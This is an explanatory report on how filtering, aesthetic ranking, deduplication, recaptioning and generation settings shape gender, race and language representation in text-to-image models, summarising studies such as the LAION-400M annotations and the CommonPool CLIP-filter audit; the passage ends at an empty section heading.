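# How filtering, aesthetic ranking, deduplication and synthetic captions shape what text-to-image models learn about people

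## What happens to images and captions before a text-to-image model is trained on them?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. Developers usually train it on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. Most of the images come from the open web, where developers also find material they do not want, such as broken files, advertisements, pornography, many copies of the same product shot, and captions that do not describe the picture. Before training, they therefore use automatic steps to discard some images and replace some captions.

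Many of the images show people. Even if nobody intends it, a step that discards pictures of one group slightly more often than pictures of another changes who appears in the data, and a step that rewrites captions changes which words are paired with which people.

### How training turns data into output

Most current systems are text-to-image diffusion models, which means that training teaches them to turn random noise into an image that fits a text description. The recipe in *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on a model with 4 billion parameters, is typical. The developers take a training image, compress it into an array of numbers $z$, and mix it with an equally large array of random noise $\epsilon$:

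$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a numerical encoding of the caption, and predicts $z-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error of that prediction over all images and noise levels. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps (30 in the base version of this model).

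Such a model tends to reproduce the proportions of its training data because it is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose 100 training images carry the caption "a photo of a doctor" and 70 of them show men. At $t=1$ the input doesn't indicate which of the 100 images it came from, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of all 100 correct answers, and men account for 70% of that average. As the noise decreases, the mixture is compatible with fewer of the images, until the prediction points towards one kind of picture. If a perfectly trained network were run from many random starting points, about 70% of the results would show men.

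The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the formal version: this type of objective is equivalent to maximum likelihood, that is, to choosing the model under which the training data would have been most probable. OpenAI drew the practical conclusion when it described the data behind its 2022 model DALL·E 2. Filtering the data can create biases in the model, or enlarge the ones already there. (Real networks are not perfectly trained, so the match is looser than this arithmetic suggests.)

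### CLIP and embeddings

People cannot review five billion images by hand, so developers usually compare pictures with text using CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that others have since rebuilt in many versions. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another converts a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training makes the two embeddings more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they do not. The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common.

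Once an image has an embedding, sorting it takes little computation. To see what their open dataset of 103.8 million images contained, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, compared each image with about 2,700 phrases of the form "a photo of a ..." and kept the five closest phrases. Developers can also train a small classifier on top of the embeddings. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of the company's software for preparing datasets, is a small network that takes an image's CLIP embedding, not its pixels, and outputs a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (sexual or otherwise "not safe for work").

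The drawback of this saving is that filters built on the same embedding are not independent checks. If CLIP places photographs of some group close to sexual imagery, every classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input starts from that placement.

### One photograph, step by step

In an invented example, a charity's website has a phone photograph of a midwife holding a newborn in a rural Kenyan clinic. A crawler, a program that goes from web page to web page, records the image's address and its alt text, the description a page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. Here the alt text is "Grace, outreach visit, March". Simple checks on the file come early. Aubin's team, for instance, drops any image smaller than 512 by 512 pixels.

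Image-text matching is meant to ensure that the caption describes the picture, since a network cannot learn what a midwife looks like from captions about something else. *Z-Image* (2025) uses a Chinese version of CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and its alt text, and discards the pairs that score low. Grace's photograph could well fail, because its caption gives a first name and a month, neither of which is visible in the picture. The Qwen team applies this filter only to images that keep their web captions, so a photograph with a new machine-written caption would not be discarded because of what the charity wrote.

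Developers use an NSFW classifier to keep the finished model from producing pornography, and they set it strictly. *Mage-Flow* uses a cut-off of 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1. Aubin and colleagues run three classifiers and remove an image if any one of them flags it, knowing that this also removes harmless pictures, which might include a photo of a newborn with bare skin.

Developers next apply an aesthetic predictor, a model that estimates how highly people would rate an image's appearance. They want the trained model to produce attractive images, so they remove low-scoring ones from its training data, and many raise the minimum score as training proceeds. In *Mage-Flow* the minimum is 4.5 for the first stage, on 1.2 billion small images, and 6.5 for the last, on 150 million large ones. A dim phone picture could therefore be used in early training but excluded from the stages that refine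 the look of the output. The standard of beauty also varies between developers. Tencent's artists wrote the criteria for the scoring model in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), while the one in *WeLM-Image* (2026) learned from comparisons between pairs of images, some judged by people and some by other models.

If the charity posted four frames from the same visit, deduplication may reduce them to one. Developers find exact copies by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files, and near-copies by comparing embeddings made for copy detection. They set different thresholds for near-copies. Aubin's team collapses pairs with a similarity above 0.75, while *Mage-Flow* uses a threshold of 0.9. Some pipelines also remove some semantic duplicates, which are images that show nearly the same content without being copies. The main purpose of deduplication is to prevent memorisation.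 OpenAI examined training images that early versions of DALL·E 2 had reproduced and found that all of them had near-duplicates in the training data.

If the photograph is still in the dataset, it gets a synthetic caption. A vision-language model, which generates text about images, might write, "A woman in a blue uniform holds a newborn baby in a small clinic." The new caption leaves out the name and any hint of the country, and adds "woman" based only on appearance. Developers recaption images because fuller descriptions make the finished model follow prompts better. The captions for HunyuanImage 3.0 range from about 30 to 1,000 words. Developers can also use the new captions to filter images. In *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the developers drop an image when its new caption matches a preset list of sensitive terms, which the paper does not include.

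### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Not every developer filters this hard. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), published in October, the Chinese company MOSI.AI and its university partners describe a pipeline that omits most of the steps above. They start from public collections, chiefly OmniCorpus, ReLAION and DataComp. They remove near-duplicates, along with pictures that their own detector identifies as AI-generated, which takes the corpus from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. There they stop, a choice they support with a small filtering experiment. Watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage go into the caption instead of disqualifying the image. (The pipeline is not filter-free: ReLAION had already been through NSFW and watermark checks when MOSI.AI took it over.)

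Google's Gemma 4 then writes a sentence, a paragraph and a detailed description for each image, using both the image and its original caption. Training uses the new text 80% of the time and the original caption 20%. If Grace's photograph had been in this dataset, the charity's caption would have accompanied it about one time in five.

| Source | Images before and after | Main steps, in order where the developers give one |
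|---|---|---|
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | 5 billion to 3 billion | deduplication and removal of AI images; recaptioning |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | over 10 billion to nearly 5 billion | exact copies; watermark, AI-image and aesthetic filters; near-duplicates; recaptioning |
| *Mage-Flow* | 10 billion to 1.3 billion | NSFW, aesthetic and other filters; deduplication; recaptioning |
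| *WeLM-Image* | 5 billion to 0.6 billion | quality, duplicate and safety filters (no order given); machine annotation; quotas per concept |
| Aubin and colleagues | 2.9 billion to 0.1 billion | size and aesthetic cut-offs; NSFW; most deduplication; watermarks; recaptioning |
| *HiDream-O1-Image* | totals not given | deduplication (about 20% removed); NSFW; aesthetic; watermarks; recaptioning |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | totals not given | deduplication and NSFW; image quality; text matching and recaptioning; aesthetic |

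Developers do not always remove duplicates at the same stage. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual sequence as a waterfall that ends with deduplication, but the developers of Qwen-Image, its leading example, remove duplicates in the first of seven stages.

The order of filters doesn't matter when each one scores images individually against a fixed threshold, since an image that fails any of them is removed. Order does matter with deduplication, because whether an image is kept depends on which similar images it is compared with. If deduplication runs first and keeps the darkest of the four clinic frames, the aesthetic filter may then remove that frame too, leaving no image of the visit. If the aesthetic filter runs first, a better frame could survive both steps. Aubin's team guards against this loss by keeping the copy with the highest resolution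 and aesthetic score.

They also publish a count at nearly every step, and some steps removed far more images than others. The size and aesthetic cut-offs, which are counted together, reduced the two largest web sources from about 2.85 billion images to 91 million, or 3% of the original number. The three NSFW classifiers later removed 1.19 million images, around 1% of the pool at that point.

Other developers disclose much less. ByteDance's report on its closed model, *Seedream 4.0* (2025), mentions billions of image-text pairs, a better deduplication method and a refined captioning model, but doesn't give thresholds or say how many images each step removed. Tencent's team complains in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* that the leading systems are mostly closed, which limits transparency. Tencent published its model's weights, but its account of filtering doesn't list a sexual-content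 filter, so readers can't tell whether it used one. None of these developers, open or closed, break down the images removed at each step by the gender, skin tone or age of the people in them.

### The keep-rate formula

That missing number is the one that matters most for representation. Call the share of a group's images that survives a filter its keep rate, $k$. If group $g$ makes up a share $p(g)$ of the images for some concept before filtering, its share afterwards is

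$$p'(g) = \frac{p(g)\,k(g)}{\sum_h p(h)\,k(h)}$$

where the sum runs over all groups $h$. With invented numbers: women are 40% of the images of doctors and have a keep rate of 0.80, while men are 60% and have a keep rate of 0.95. The survivors are 0.32 and 0.57 of the original set, 0.89 in all, and 0.32/0.89 is about 36%. OpenAI illustrates the same arithmetic with pets. A filter that removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats turns an even split into one third dogs and two thirds cats.

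A filter's effect on each group's share of the dataset depends only on the ratio between the groups' keep rates. A filter that discards nine images in ten doesn't change the shares if it discards the same proportion of each group. Small differences compound over successive filters because the keep rates multiply. If a second filter keeps 50% of the remaining images of women and 60% of the remaining images of men, the women's share falls from 36% to 32%.

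The number of images a step removes also limits how far it can shift the dataset's overall makeup. If women appear in half the images and a step removes 1% of the set, their share cannot drop below about 49.5%, even if every discarded image showed a woman. There is no useful limit when a step keeps only 3%. This is a reason to examine aesthetic cut-offs at least as closely as NSFW filters, although 1% of a whole dataset can be a large part of a narrow concept, such as beach photographs.

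Filters alone also no longer determine each group's share of the training data. *WeLM-Image* sets a quota of images for each concept in a large vocabulary, and *Mage-Flow* samples frequent subjects less often than proportional sampling would. When images have unequal chances of selection, each $k$ in the formula must be multiplied by the group's average sampling weight.

### Kinds of bias

Representation bias means that a group appears more or less often than a stated reference share. The choice of reference matters. If 36% of the doctors shown are women, that is low compared with women's half of the population, but may be high compared with their share of a particular country's medical register. The groups are usually defined by perceived gender or perceived race, which people or models label from appearance and which may differ from how the person identifies.

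Association bias means that a group is tied more strongly than others to particular roles, traits or settings. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a group $g$ and a concept $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(g,c)}{p(g)\,p(c)}$$

A PMI of zero means that two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point means a doubling. If women are in 40% of all images of people but in 80% of the images of nurses, the PMI of "woman" and "nurse" is $\log_2(0.8/0.4)=1$. If the remaining images show men, the PMI of "man" and "nurse" is $\log_2(0.2/0.6)$, or about −1.6. The measure is unreliable for rare pairs because a handful of images can produce a high value. It also doesn't measure representation, since a dataset can be half women and still show nearly all of them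 in kitchens.

A processing step can reduce bias in what a group is associated with while worsening bias in how often the group appears, or the reverse. If a dataset has 400 images of women, 100 of them sexualised, and 600 of men, 10 of them sexualised, a perfect NSFW filter removes all 110 sexualised images. This eliminates the association between women and sexual content but lowers women's share of the images from 40% to 34%. This is relocated bias, in which a step lowers one measured skew while raising another, or moves it to another group, concept or stage.

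### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence about data comes from counting what a filter removes. OpenAI did this by comparing how often words like "woman" occurred in the captions before and after filtering, which requires data from both stages. Aubin's team had a vision-language model label about 5 million images from the finished dataset and found mostly European and North American settings, few very light or very dark skin tones, and a rough balance of genders. They attribute the skews largely to the dataset's sources. They may be right, but labelling only the images that were kept cannot show how much of the skew came from the web and how much came from a cut-off that kept 3%.

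A count also doesn't show whether the step changes the model's output. Finding out requires training models with and without the step while keeping everything else the same, as OpenAI did for its sexual and violent content filters with GLIDE, a forerunner of DALL·E 2. Such experiments provide the best evidence about causes, but they are expensive, so the models are often small or old, and the results cover only what the experimenters measure. Aubin and colleagues trained one model on their curated images and another on an equally large random sample from the raw pool. The model trained on curated images scored better on prompt-following, image-text similarity and aesthetics. The researchers report no comparison of the people in the two models' pictures, and because the whole pipeline changed at once, such a comparison could not have shown which step caused any difference.

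Audits of finished models come closest to measuring what users get. An auditor requests "a photo of a nurse" a few hundred times and counts who appears. If the training data is unknown, however, the auditor cannot trace a skew to its origin. ByteDance, for example, trains *Seedream 4.0* further on human preferences after the main training, and uses a separate model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. A shortage of male nurses in its output could come from the web, a filter, the preference training or the rewriter, and the company has published too little for an outsider to tell which.

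## How closely does a model reproduce the make-up of its training data?

A perfectly trained model would reproduce the proportions of its training data. To find out how close a real model comes, researchers need to know who appears in its training images and which words accompany them. Until recently they had this information only for small parts of the web-scale datasets. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, produced it for about 90% of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with their alt text. (The rest had vanished from the web.)

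### Who appears in LAION-400M

An object detector first drew a box around each person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human labels below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. When an annotator checked 200 images, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% missed a person.

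Three vision-language models labelled perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. The team then trained a classifier on 100,000 examples, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used it to label the full set. They labelled perceived race in much the same way, but started from images whose alt text contained a country name or other term linked to one of seven groups.

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. They never chose "female" where the classifier had chosen "male", or the reverse. Agreement on race was much lower. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the people scored 0.638 with the classifier and 0.654 with each other. The classifier is therefore about as good a judge of perceived race as a second person would be, but neither is very good. Disagreement was especially high among the White, Latino and Middle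 Eastern labels.

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. White people are the largest racial group at roughly 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no visible clue to race. LAION-400M had already been filtered by image-text matching and deduplicated, so these counts cover only the images that remained.

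The captions are also skewed. Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset. Men's share was 57% higher among the crime-related images. Men make up a little over half of the images with a clear gender, so this puts them in about four fifths of the crime-related ones. Black people's share was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, about three times their share of the dataset. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were 13% to 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

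The word list is rough. It includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", so some of these captions will describe a lawyer, a victim or a phone charger. This makes the figures a less reliable measure of how often the web calls someone a criminal. It matters less for describing the training data, because the model trains on the word and the face together, whatever the person in the picture did.

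*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that compares eight text-to-image models, uses their outputs to argue that associations like these can't come from scarcity alone. If a group's rarity in the data were the only problem, models should leave that group out in every context, but their errors lean towards stereotypes.

### From captions to generated pictures

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to check whether skews in the data predict skews in a model. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the images that show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then gave prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" to two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image diffusion model. They aimed for 100 pictures per word, each showing a single person with a clear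 gender, and again calculated the share showing women.

A straight line through the results accounts for 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 ($R^2$ = 0.64) and 63% for version 1.4. How often "sailor" accompanies a woman in the dataset is therefore a fairly good predictor of how often the model will draw a female sailor. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, because with 100 pictures a true share of 50% will often come out as 45% or 55%.

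This is the best large-scale evidence that training data and output are linked, but it is still a correlation. Nobody retrained Stable Diffusion on rebalanced captions to see whether its images of sailors changed. LAION-400M is also a stand-in for the model's actual training images, which came from subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B. The researchers expect the two collections to have similar content. The two versions of Stable Diffusion score almost the same, even though 1.4 had further training on images selected for visual appeal. The test covers only perceived, binary gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair a given word with someone who isn't White. The 206% figure therefore describes only captions, and it is unknown how far it carries over into generated images.

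A high $R^2$ also doesn't mean that the shares in a model's output match those in its training data. If a model doubled every departure from an even split, turning 40% women into 30% and 60% into 70%, all of its points would lie on a straight line and $R^2$ would be 1, but its output would be far more skewed than its data.

### The dispute over amplification

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured that exaggeration directly. They chose 62 occupations, sampled 500 training captions that mention each one, and generated 500 images per occupation from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, amplification is

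$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

Engineers were 25% women in the training images and 10% in the output, so $A = 40-25 = 15$ points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4. (They left out occupations whose majority gender flipped between data and output.)

A model trained to match its data has no obvious reason to exaggerate the imbalances in it, and most of the apparent exaggeration came from how the model's output was compared with the training data. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. A gender word appeared in the captions of 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. The test prompts never mention gender, so they resemble only the captions that leave it out. For engineers, women appear in 40% of the images whose captions mention gender but in 10% of those whose captions don't,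 which is the same share as in the model's output.

Captions also use occupation words in other senses. A search for "president" finds the president of Planned Parenthood and a basketball team's president of operations, while the prompt mostly produces heads of state. The researchers therefore also tried using only the 500 captions whose text embeddings were closest to the prompt's. They then used the training captions as prompts.

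| Training captions compared | Prompts | Average amplification, version 1.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | short test prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | short test prompts | 8.66 |
| Closest to the prompt | short test prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words | short test prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that mention the occupation | the same captions | 0.68 |
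| Without gender words | the same captions | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates amplification, since many of those prompts state the gender and the model nearly always generates it. The 2.05 figure is a better estimate, but it averages over many different captions, which can hide amplification. If half of the captions lead to 80% women and half to 20%, a model could shift those shares to 90% and 10% without changing the 50% average. With short prompts, the amplification that remains after both corrections depends heavily on wording. It is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". So about two thirds of the apparent amplification was an artefact of the comparison, and some of the rest is probably real.

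Later work often omits the correction. For example, the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still uses the drop from 25% to 10% for engineers to illustrate amplification.

A group's overall share can be the wrong number to watch when filtering data. In a set of 100 images of engineers with the proportions above, 50 have captions with a gender word, 20 of them showing women, and 50 have plain captions without one, 5 of them showing women. A filter that removes ten of the women with gendered captions cuts the overall share of women from 25% to 17%, but leaves their share among plain captions at 10%. A filter that removes the five women with plain captions cuts the overall share only to 21%, but the plain-caption share to zero. Someone who types "engineer" would probably notice the second filter more, although it removed half as many women. Real networks share what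 they learn between captions, so each filter would also have some effect on the other kind of prompt. Rewriting the captions could have the same effect without removing any images.

### Settings at generation time

Two people can also get different proportions from the same trained model. Most text-to-image systems use guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_y$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$, and the program combines them:

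$$\hat v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_y - v_\varnothing)$$

At a guidance scale of $w=1$, this is just the model's prediction given the prompt. Higher values give pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

A simplified case shows what this does to groups. Suppose gender is the only feature of a picture that guidance responds to. Let $r_y$ be the odds of a woman for some prompt without guidance, and $r_\varnothing$ the odds with no prompt at all. The distribution that guidance aims for then has odds of

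$$r_w = r_y^{\,w}\; r_\varnothing^{\,1-w}$$

If women are 40% of the doctors a model generates without guidance and 50% of the people it generates without a prompt, guidance at $w=2$ lowers the share of women among doctors to 31%. If women are 60% of the people generated without a prompt, the share falls to 23%. Adding women to a dataset without adding women doctors could therefore reduce the share of women among the doctors the model generates.

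Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found signs that guidance moves a model's output away from the make-up of its training data. They trained a small model on coloured digits, with digits standing in for occupations and colours for gender. With guidance off, its output was within about 2 percentage points of the training shares, and the gap widened as guidance rose. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, the share of women for an occupation varied by 15.9 points on average between guidance scales of 1 and 5.

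They then compared the direction of the shifts with US workforce statistics. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance enlarged the majority in 96.2% of their tests on mostly male occupations but in only 39.6% of those on mostly female ones. They attribute this difference to the model's unprompted pictures, which lean female, so guidance pushes towards men. When they shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, the difference shrank. They suspect that rebalancing during training caused the lean, but this is unconfirmed because FLUX.2's data is not public. Guidance had no such consistent effect on race. On Stable Diffusion 3, it enlarged the racial majority for "author" and reduced it for "singer".

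The number of steps a model takes from noise to picture also affects how skewed its output is. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only this setting. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. In their smaller experiments, where they knew the training shares, the same model could be less skewed than its data at one setting and more skewed at another. They lean towards using a very large number of steps to find out what the model has learned, because this follows the learned equations most exactly. That is reasonable for theoretical work, but an auditor who wants to know what users see would do better with the default settings, or with the approach of Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness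 Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, who judge a model by its largest gap over a range of guidance scales.

Amplification can also occur without a prompt or guidance. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained several networks on the same celebrity photographs, 41.68% of which show men. The shallowest network produced 40.33% men and the deepest 28.85%. A shallow network with about as many parameters as the deepest one produced 40.85%, so the cause seems to be depth rather than size. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a diffusion model trained on FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by gender, also produced a larger share of men than its training data contained.

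### What a change in the data can do

A filter that changes who appears beside a given kind of caption will probably move the output in the same direction, but the size of the shift is much harder to predict. In the earlier example, a filter lowers women's share of doctors in the data from 40% to 36%. Under the simplified formula, with an even split in unprompted pictures and $w=2$, that four-point drop becomes a seven-point drop in the output, from 31% to 24%.

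Where the skew is already extreme, a change in the data produces a smaller change in the output. Doubling women's share of the training images for an occupation from 5% to 10% would raise their share of the output only from 0.3% to 1.2%, which an auditor with a few hundred pictures could easily miss. The auditor might then conclude that the data doesn't matter, when the guidance scale had made the effect too small to notice.

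Nobody can yet replace this toy arithmetic with a dependable forecast. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers can predict a model's training loss, its average error, before an expensive run, but that predicting its biases this way is still an open challenge. Researchers therefore still need training experiments, and must hold the prompts, guidance scale and number of steps fixed as well as the training setup.

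## Whom does image-text matching with CLIP leave out?

Image-text matching can remove most of a dataset in one step, so it matters which image-caption pairs fail. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of this step, reports that the developers of LAION-5B began it with about 50 billion pairs and kept about 5 billion.

The filter discards a pair if the cosine similarity between the image and its alt text is below a threshold. *LAION-400M* (2021) uses a threshold of 0.3, chosen by inspecting examples, and the English part of LAION-5B uses 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering the same web data, instead keeps the top-scoring 30% of pairs. The cutoff for that 30% is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another, so scores don't measure caption quality on a fixed scale.

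### What a low score can mean

Low-scoring captions are often bad. On the home pages of a million popular websites, about one in nine images with alt text had uninformative text, such as "blank". But an accurate caption can also score low if its language, or what the picture shows, was rare in CLIP's training data. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on English. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes the general problem that training only on what a filter model selects amounts to "exploiting its existing knowledge".

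CLIP's associations also affect the score. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they wrote. The one that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold would keep only the false caption. Only the housewife caption mentions her smile and clothes, which may explain some of the gap. The example shows that a sexist caption can outscore an accurate one, but not that this happens often.

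### The audit of CommonPool

Hong's team applied the 0.243 threshold to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, DataComp's collection of web images, and about 3.84 million passed. Web images don't come with demographic records, so the researchers inferred groups by searching captions for identity words, running face-analysis software on the images, detecting the language of the text, and locating websites by domain and IP address.

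Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed CLIP filtering less often than captions with other identity words. This may be partly because sexual orientation is rarely visible, so even a truthful caption contains a word that matches nothing in the picture.

Captions that mention "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, but pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. Amazon's Rekognition software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. Among these, images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. Both can be true because a caption that names a person usually describes the picture, while many pictures of women have captions that never mention a woman. Those captions probably fail most often, and they most resemble a short prompt such as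 "a photo of an engineer".

Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification". The filter keeps a smaller fraction of the data for a group that is already scarce, which makes the group even scarcer. The table converts their figures into shares.

| Group | Share before | Keep rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, labelled by Rekognition | 41% | about 25% | 38% |
| Women, labelled from CLIP embeddings | 44% | 25% | 42% |
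| English captions | 36% | 48% | about 57% |

The gender shift is real but small, at two or three percentage points. The second row is a partial check on the first because it uses a different labelling method on the same images. Among people over 20, women were rarer than men and less likely to pass, and the gap was substantial at older ages. Under 20, the reverse was true, so the "younger men" whom the paper lists among the excluded are mostly boys and teenagers.

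The shift in language is far larger. English captions went from about a third of the data to more than half, and Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest keep rates. Websites from non-Western countries also lost more of their images. Among English captions alone, the gap between countries shrank and some non-Western regions did well, which suggests that much of the geographical skew comes from language.

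Race doesn't fit the pattern. White faces made up 66.8% of the labelled images, but the filter kept them at a lower rate than Latino or Black faces, and only Asian faces had a lower rate. This is surprising because in OpenAI's own tests, as Birhane and colleagues recount, CLIP put about 14% of photographs of Black people into categories such as "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". A known bias in CLIP is therefore a poor predictor of which group a CLIP filter will remove. The racial labels are also unreliable. They come from comparing CLIP embeddings with those of 597 reference people, and on held-out reference photographs the method was right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

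The researchers also looked for association bias by comparing how often captions containing a given word passed the filter when they were about women and when they were about men. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they were about men, and those with "queen" or "girl" when they were about women. These examples come from a list of the words with the widest gaps. Some of those gaps may rest on little more than 100 captions, and the men's list also includes "texas" and "comfortable", so some of the differences are surely noise.

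### Is it the caption or the person?

These keep rates can't establish that CLIP gives people lower scores because of their appearance. Hong's team points out that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text. Stock-photo sites, which depend on accurate descriptions, had by far the highest keep rate of any type of website. If older men appear in stock photographs more often than older women do, even a filter that scored captions without bias would keep more of the men.

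A test in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) partly supports this explanation. CLIP was better at matching images with their captions when the images showed men than when they showed women, and a gap remained after the researchers covered up the people. Something in the captions must therefore contribute to the gap.

Other tests point to CLIP itself. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) examines CLIPScore, which grades captions by the same similarity that the filter uses. Its accuracy in telling good captions from bad ones differed significantly between men and women for over half of the words tested. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which captions with the gender words taken out retrieved men in about 6.4 of the top 10 images. If the same preference operates in a filter, "a person riding a bicycle" will pass a little more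 easily when the cyclist is a man. (The 6.4 also depends on how many men were in the test set.)

*SynthFaces* (2026) reports a similar result with synthetic images, which unequal alt text cannot explain. The developers generated faces from demographic labels, then used vision-language models to discard faces that had visible flaws or didn't match their labels. Filtering improved image quality but made the balance of ages worse, because some age groups had more bad images than others. The likely cause is the image generator, which may draw some ages less well than others.

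A new caption can get a picture through the CLIP filter if the problem was poor alt text, but it may not help if CLIP represents the subject poorly.

### What the filter does to a trained model

The best evidence on the effects of CLIP filtering comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. They trained the same CLIP-like model separately on three datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each: a random sample of English web data, English pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on unfiltered web data.

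| Test, after 30 billion training examples | Random English | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks (error, %) | 23.2 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Cultural diversity (error, %) | 49.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| "Male" versus "female" (points from an even split) | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

CLIP filtering improves results on standard benchmarks, such as naming the object in a photograph, as the first row shows. DataComp likewise reports its best results from a recipe that included a CLIP filter. The benefit is greatest when computing power is limited. After 1 billion training examples, the filter cut the error on standard benchmarks by 3.4 points and raised the cultural error by only 0.8. After 30 billion, it cut the standard error by 1.1 points and raised the cultural error by 5.5.

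Most of the cultural loss was in identifying which country or region a photograph came from, where errors rose by 8 to 10 points. Errors in recognising household objects and landmarks rose by 1 or 2 points, and for everyday objects the rise was at least as large in Europe as in Africa. So the filtered model mainly lost information about what makes one place look different from another, rather than simply getting worse at non-Western images.

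The last row, unlike the others, shows an improvement. It measures how often a model assigns the label "male" rather than "female" to a random photograph, usually of something that has no gender. CLIP filtering roughly halved the imbalance, and although the figure fluctuated during training, it was below that of the unfiltered model at every checkpoint. This is a fairly clear case of relocated bias, because the geographic results got worse while one gender measure improved. It doesn't contradict the fall in women's share in CommonPool, because the default label for a picture of a teapot doesn't measure how many women are in a dataset.

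In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 existing CLIP models. They measured, in standard deviations, how much closer one group's embeddings lie to pleasant words and images than another group's. Models trained on DFN, a dataset selected by a neural network, scored 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a smaller dataset in which "person" replaces names. Models trained on LAION scored 0.33 higher than those trained on CC12M. The researchers blame the higher scores on filters designed to improve performance.

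That reading is too strong. MetaCLIP, a dataset built without any model-based filter, scored 0.31 higher, almost the same as LAION. The comparison also combines tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. A model that has learned more about the world should score higher on the flower and instrument tests, which measure harmless preferences.

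All of these models match images with text rather than generate images. They are still relevant to image generation because systems such as Stable Diffusion use a CLIP model to encode the prompt. However, none of these experiments shows how a CLIP filter changes the people in generated images.

### When several filters share an embedding

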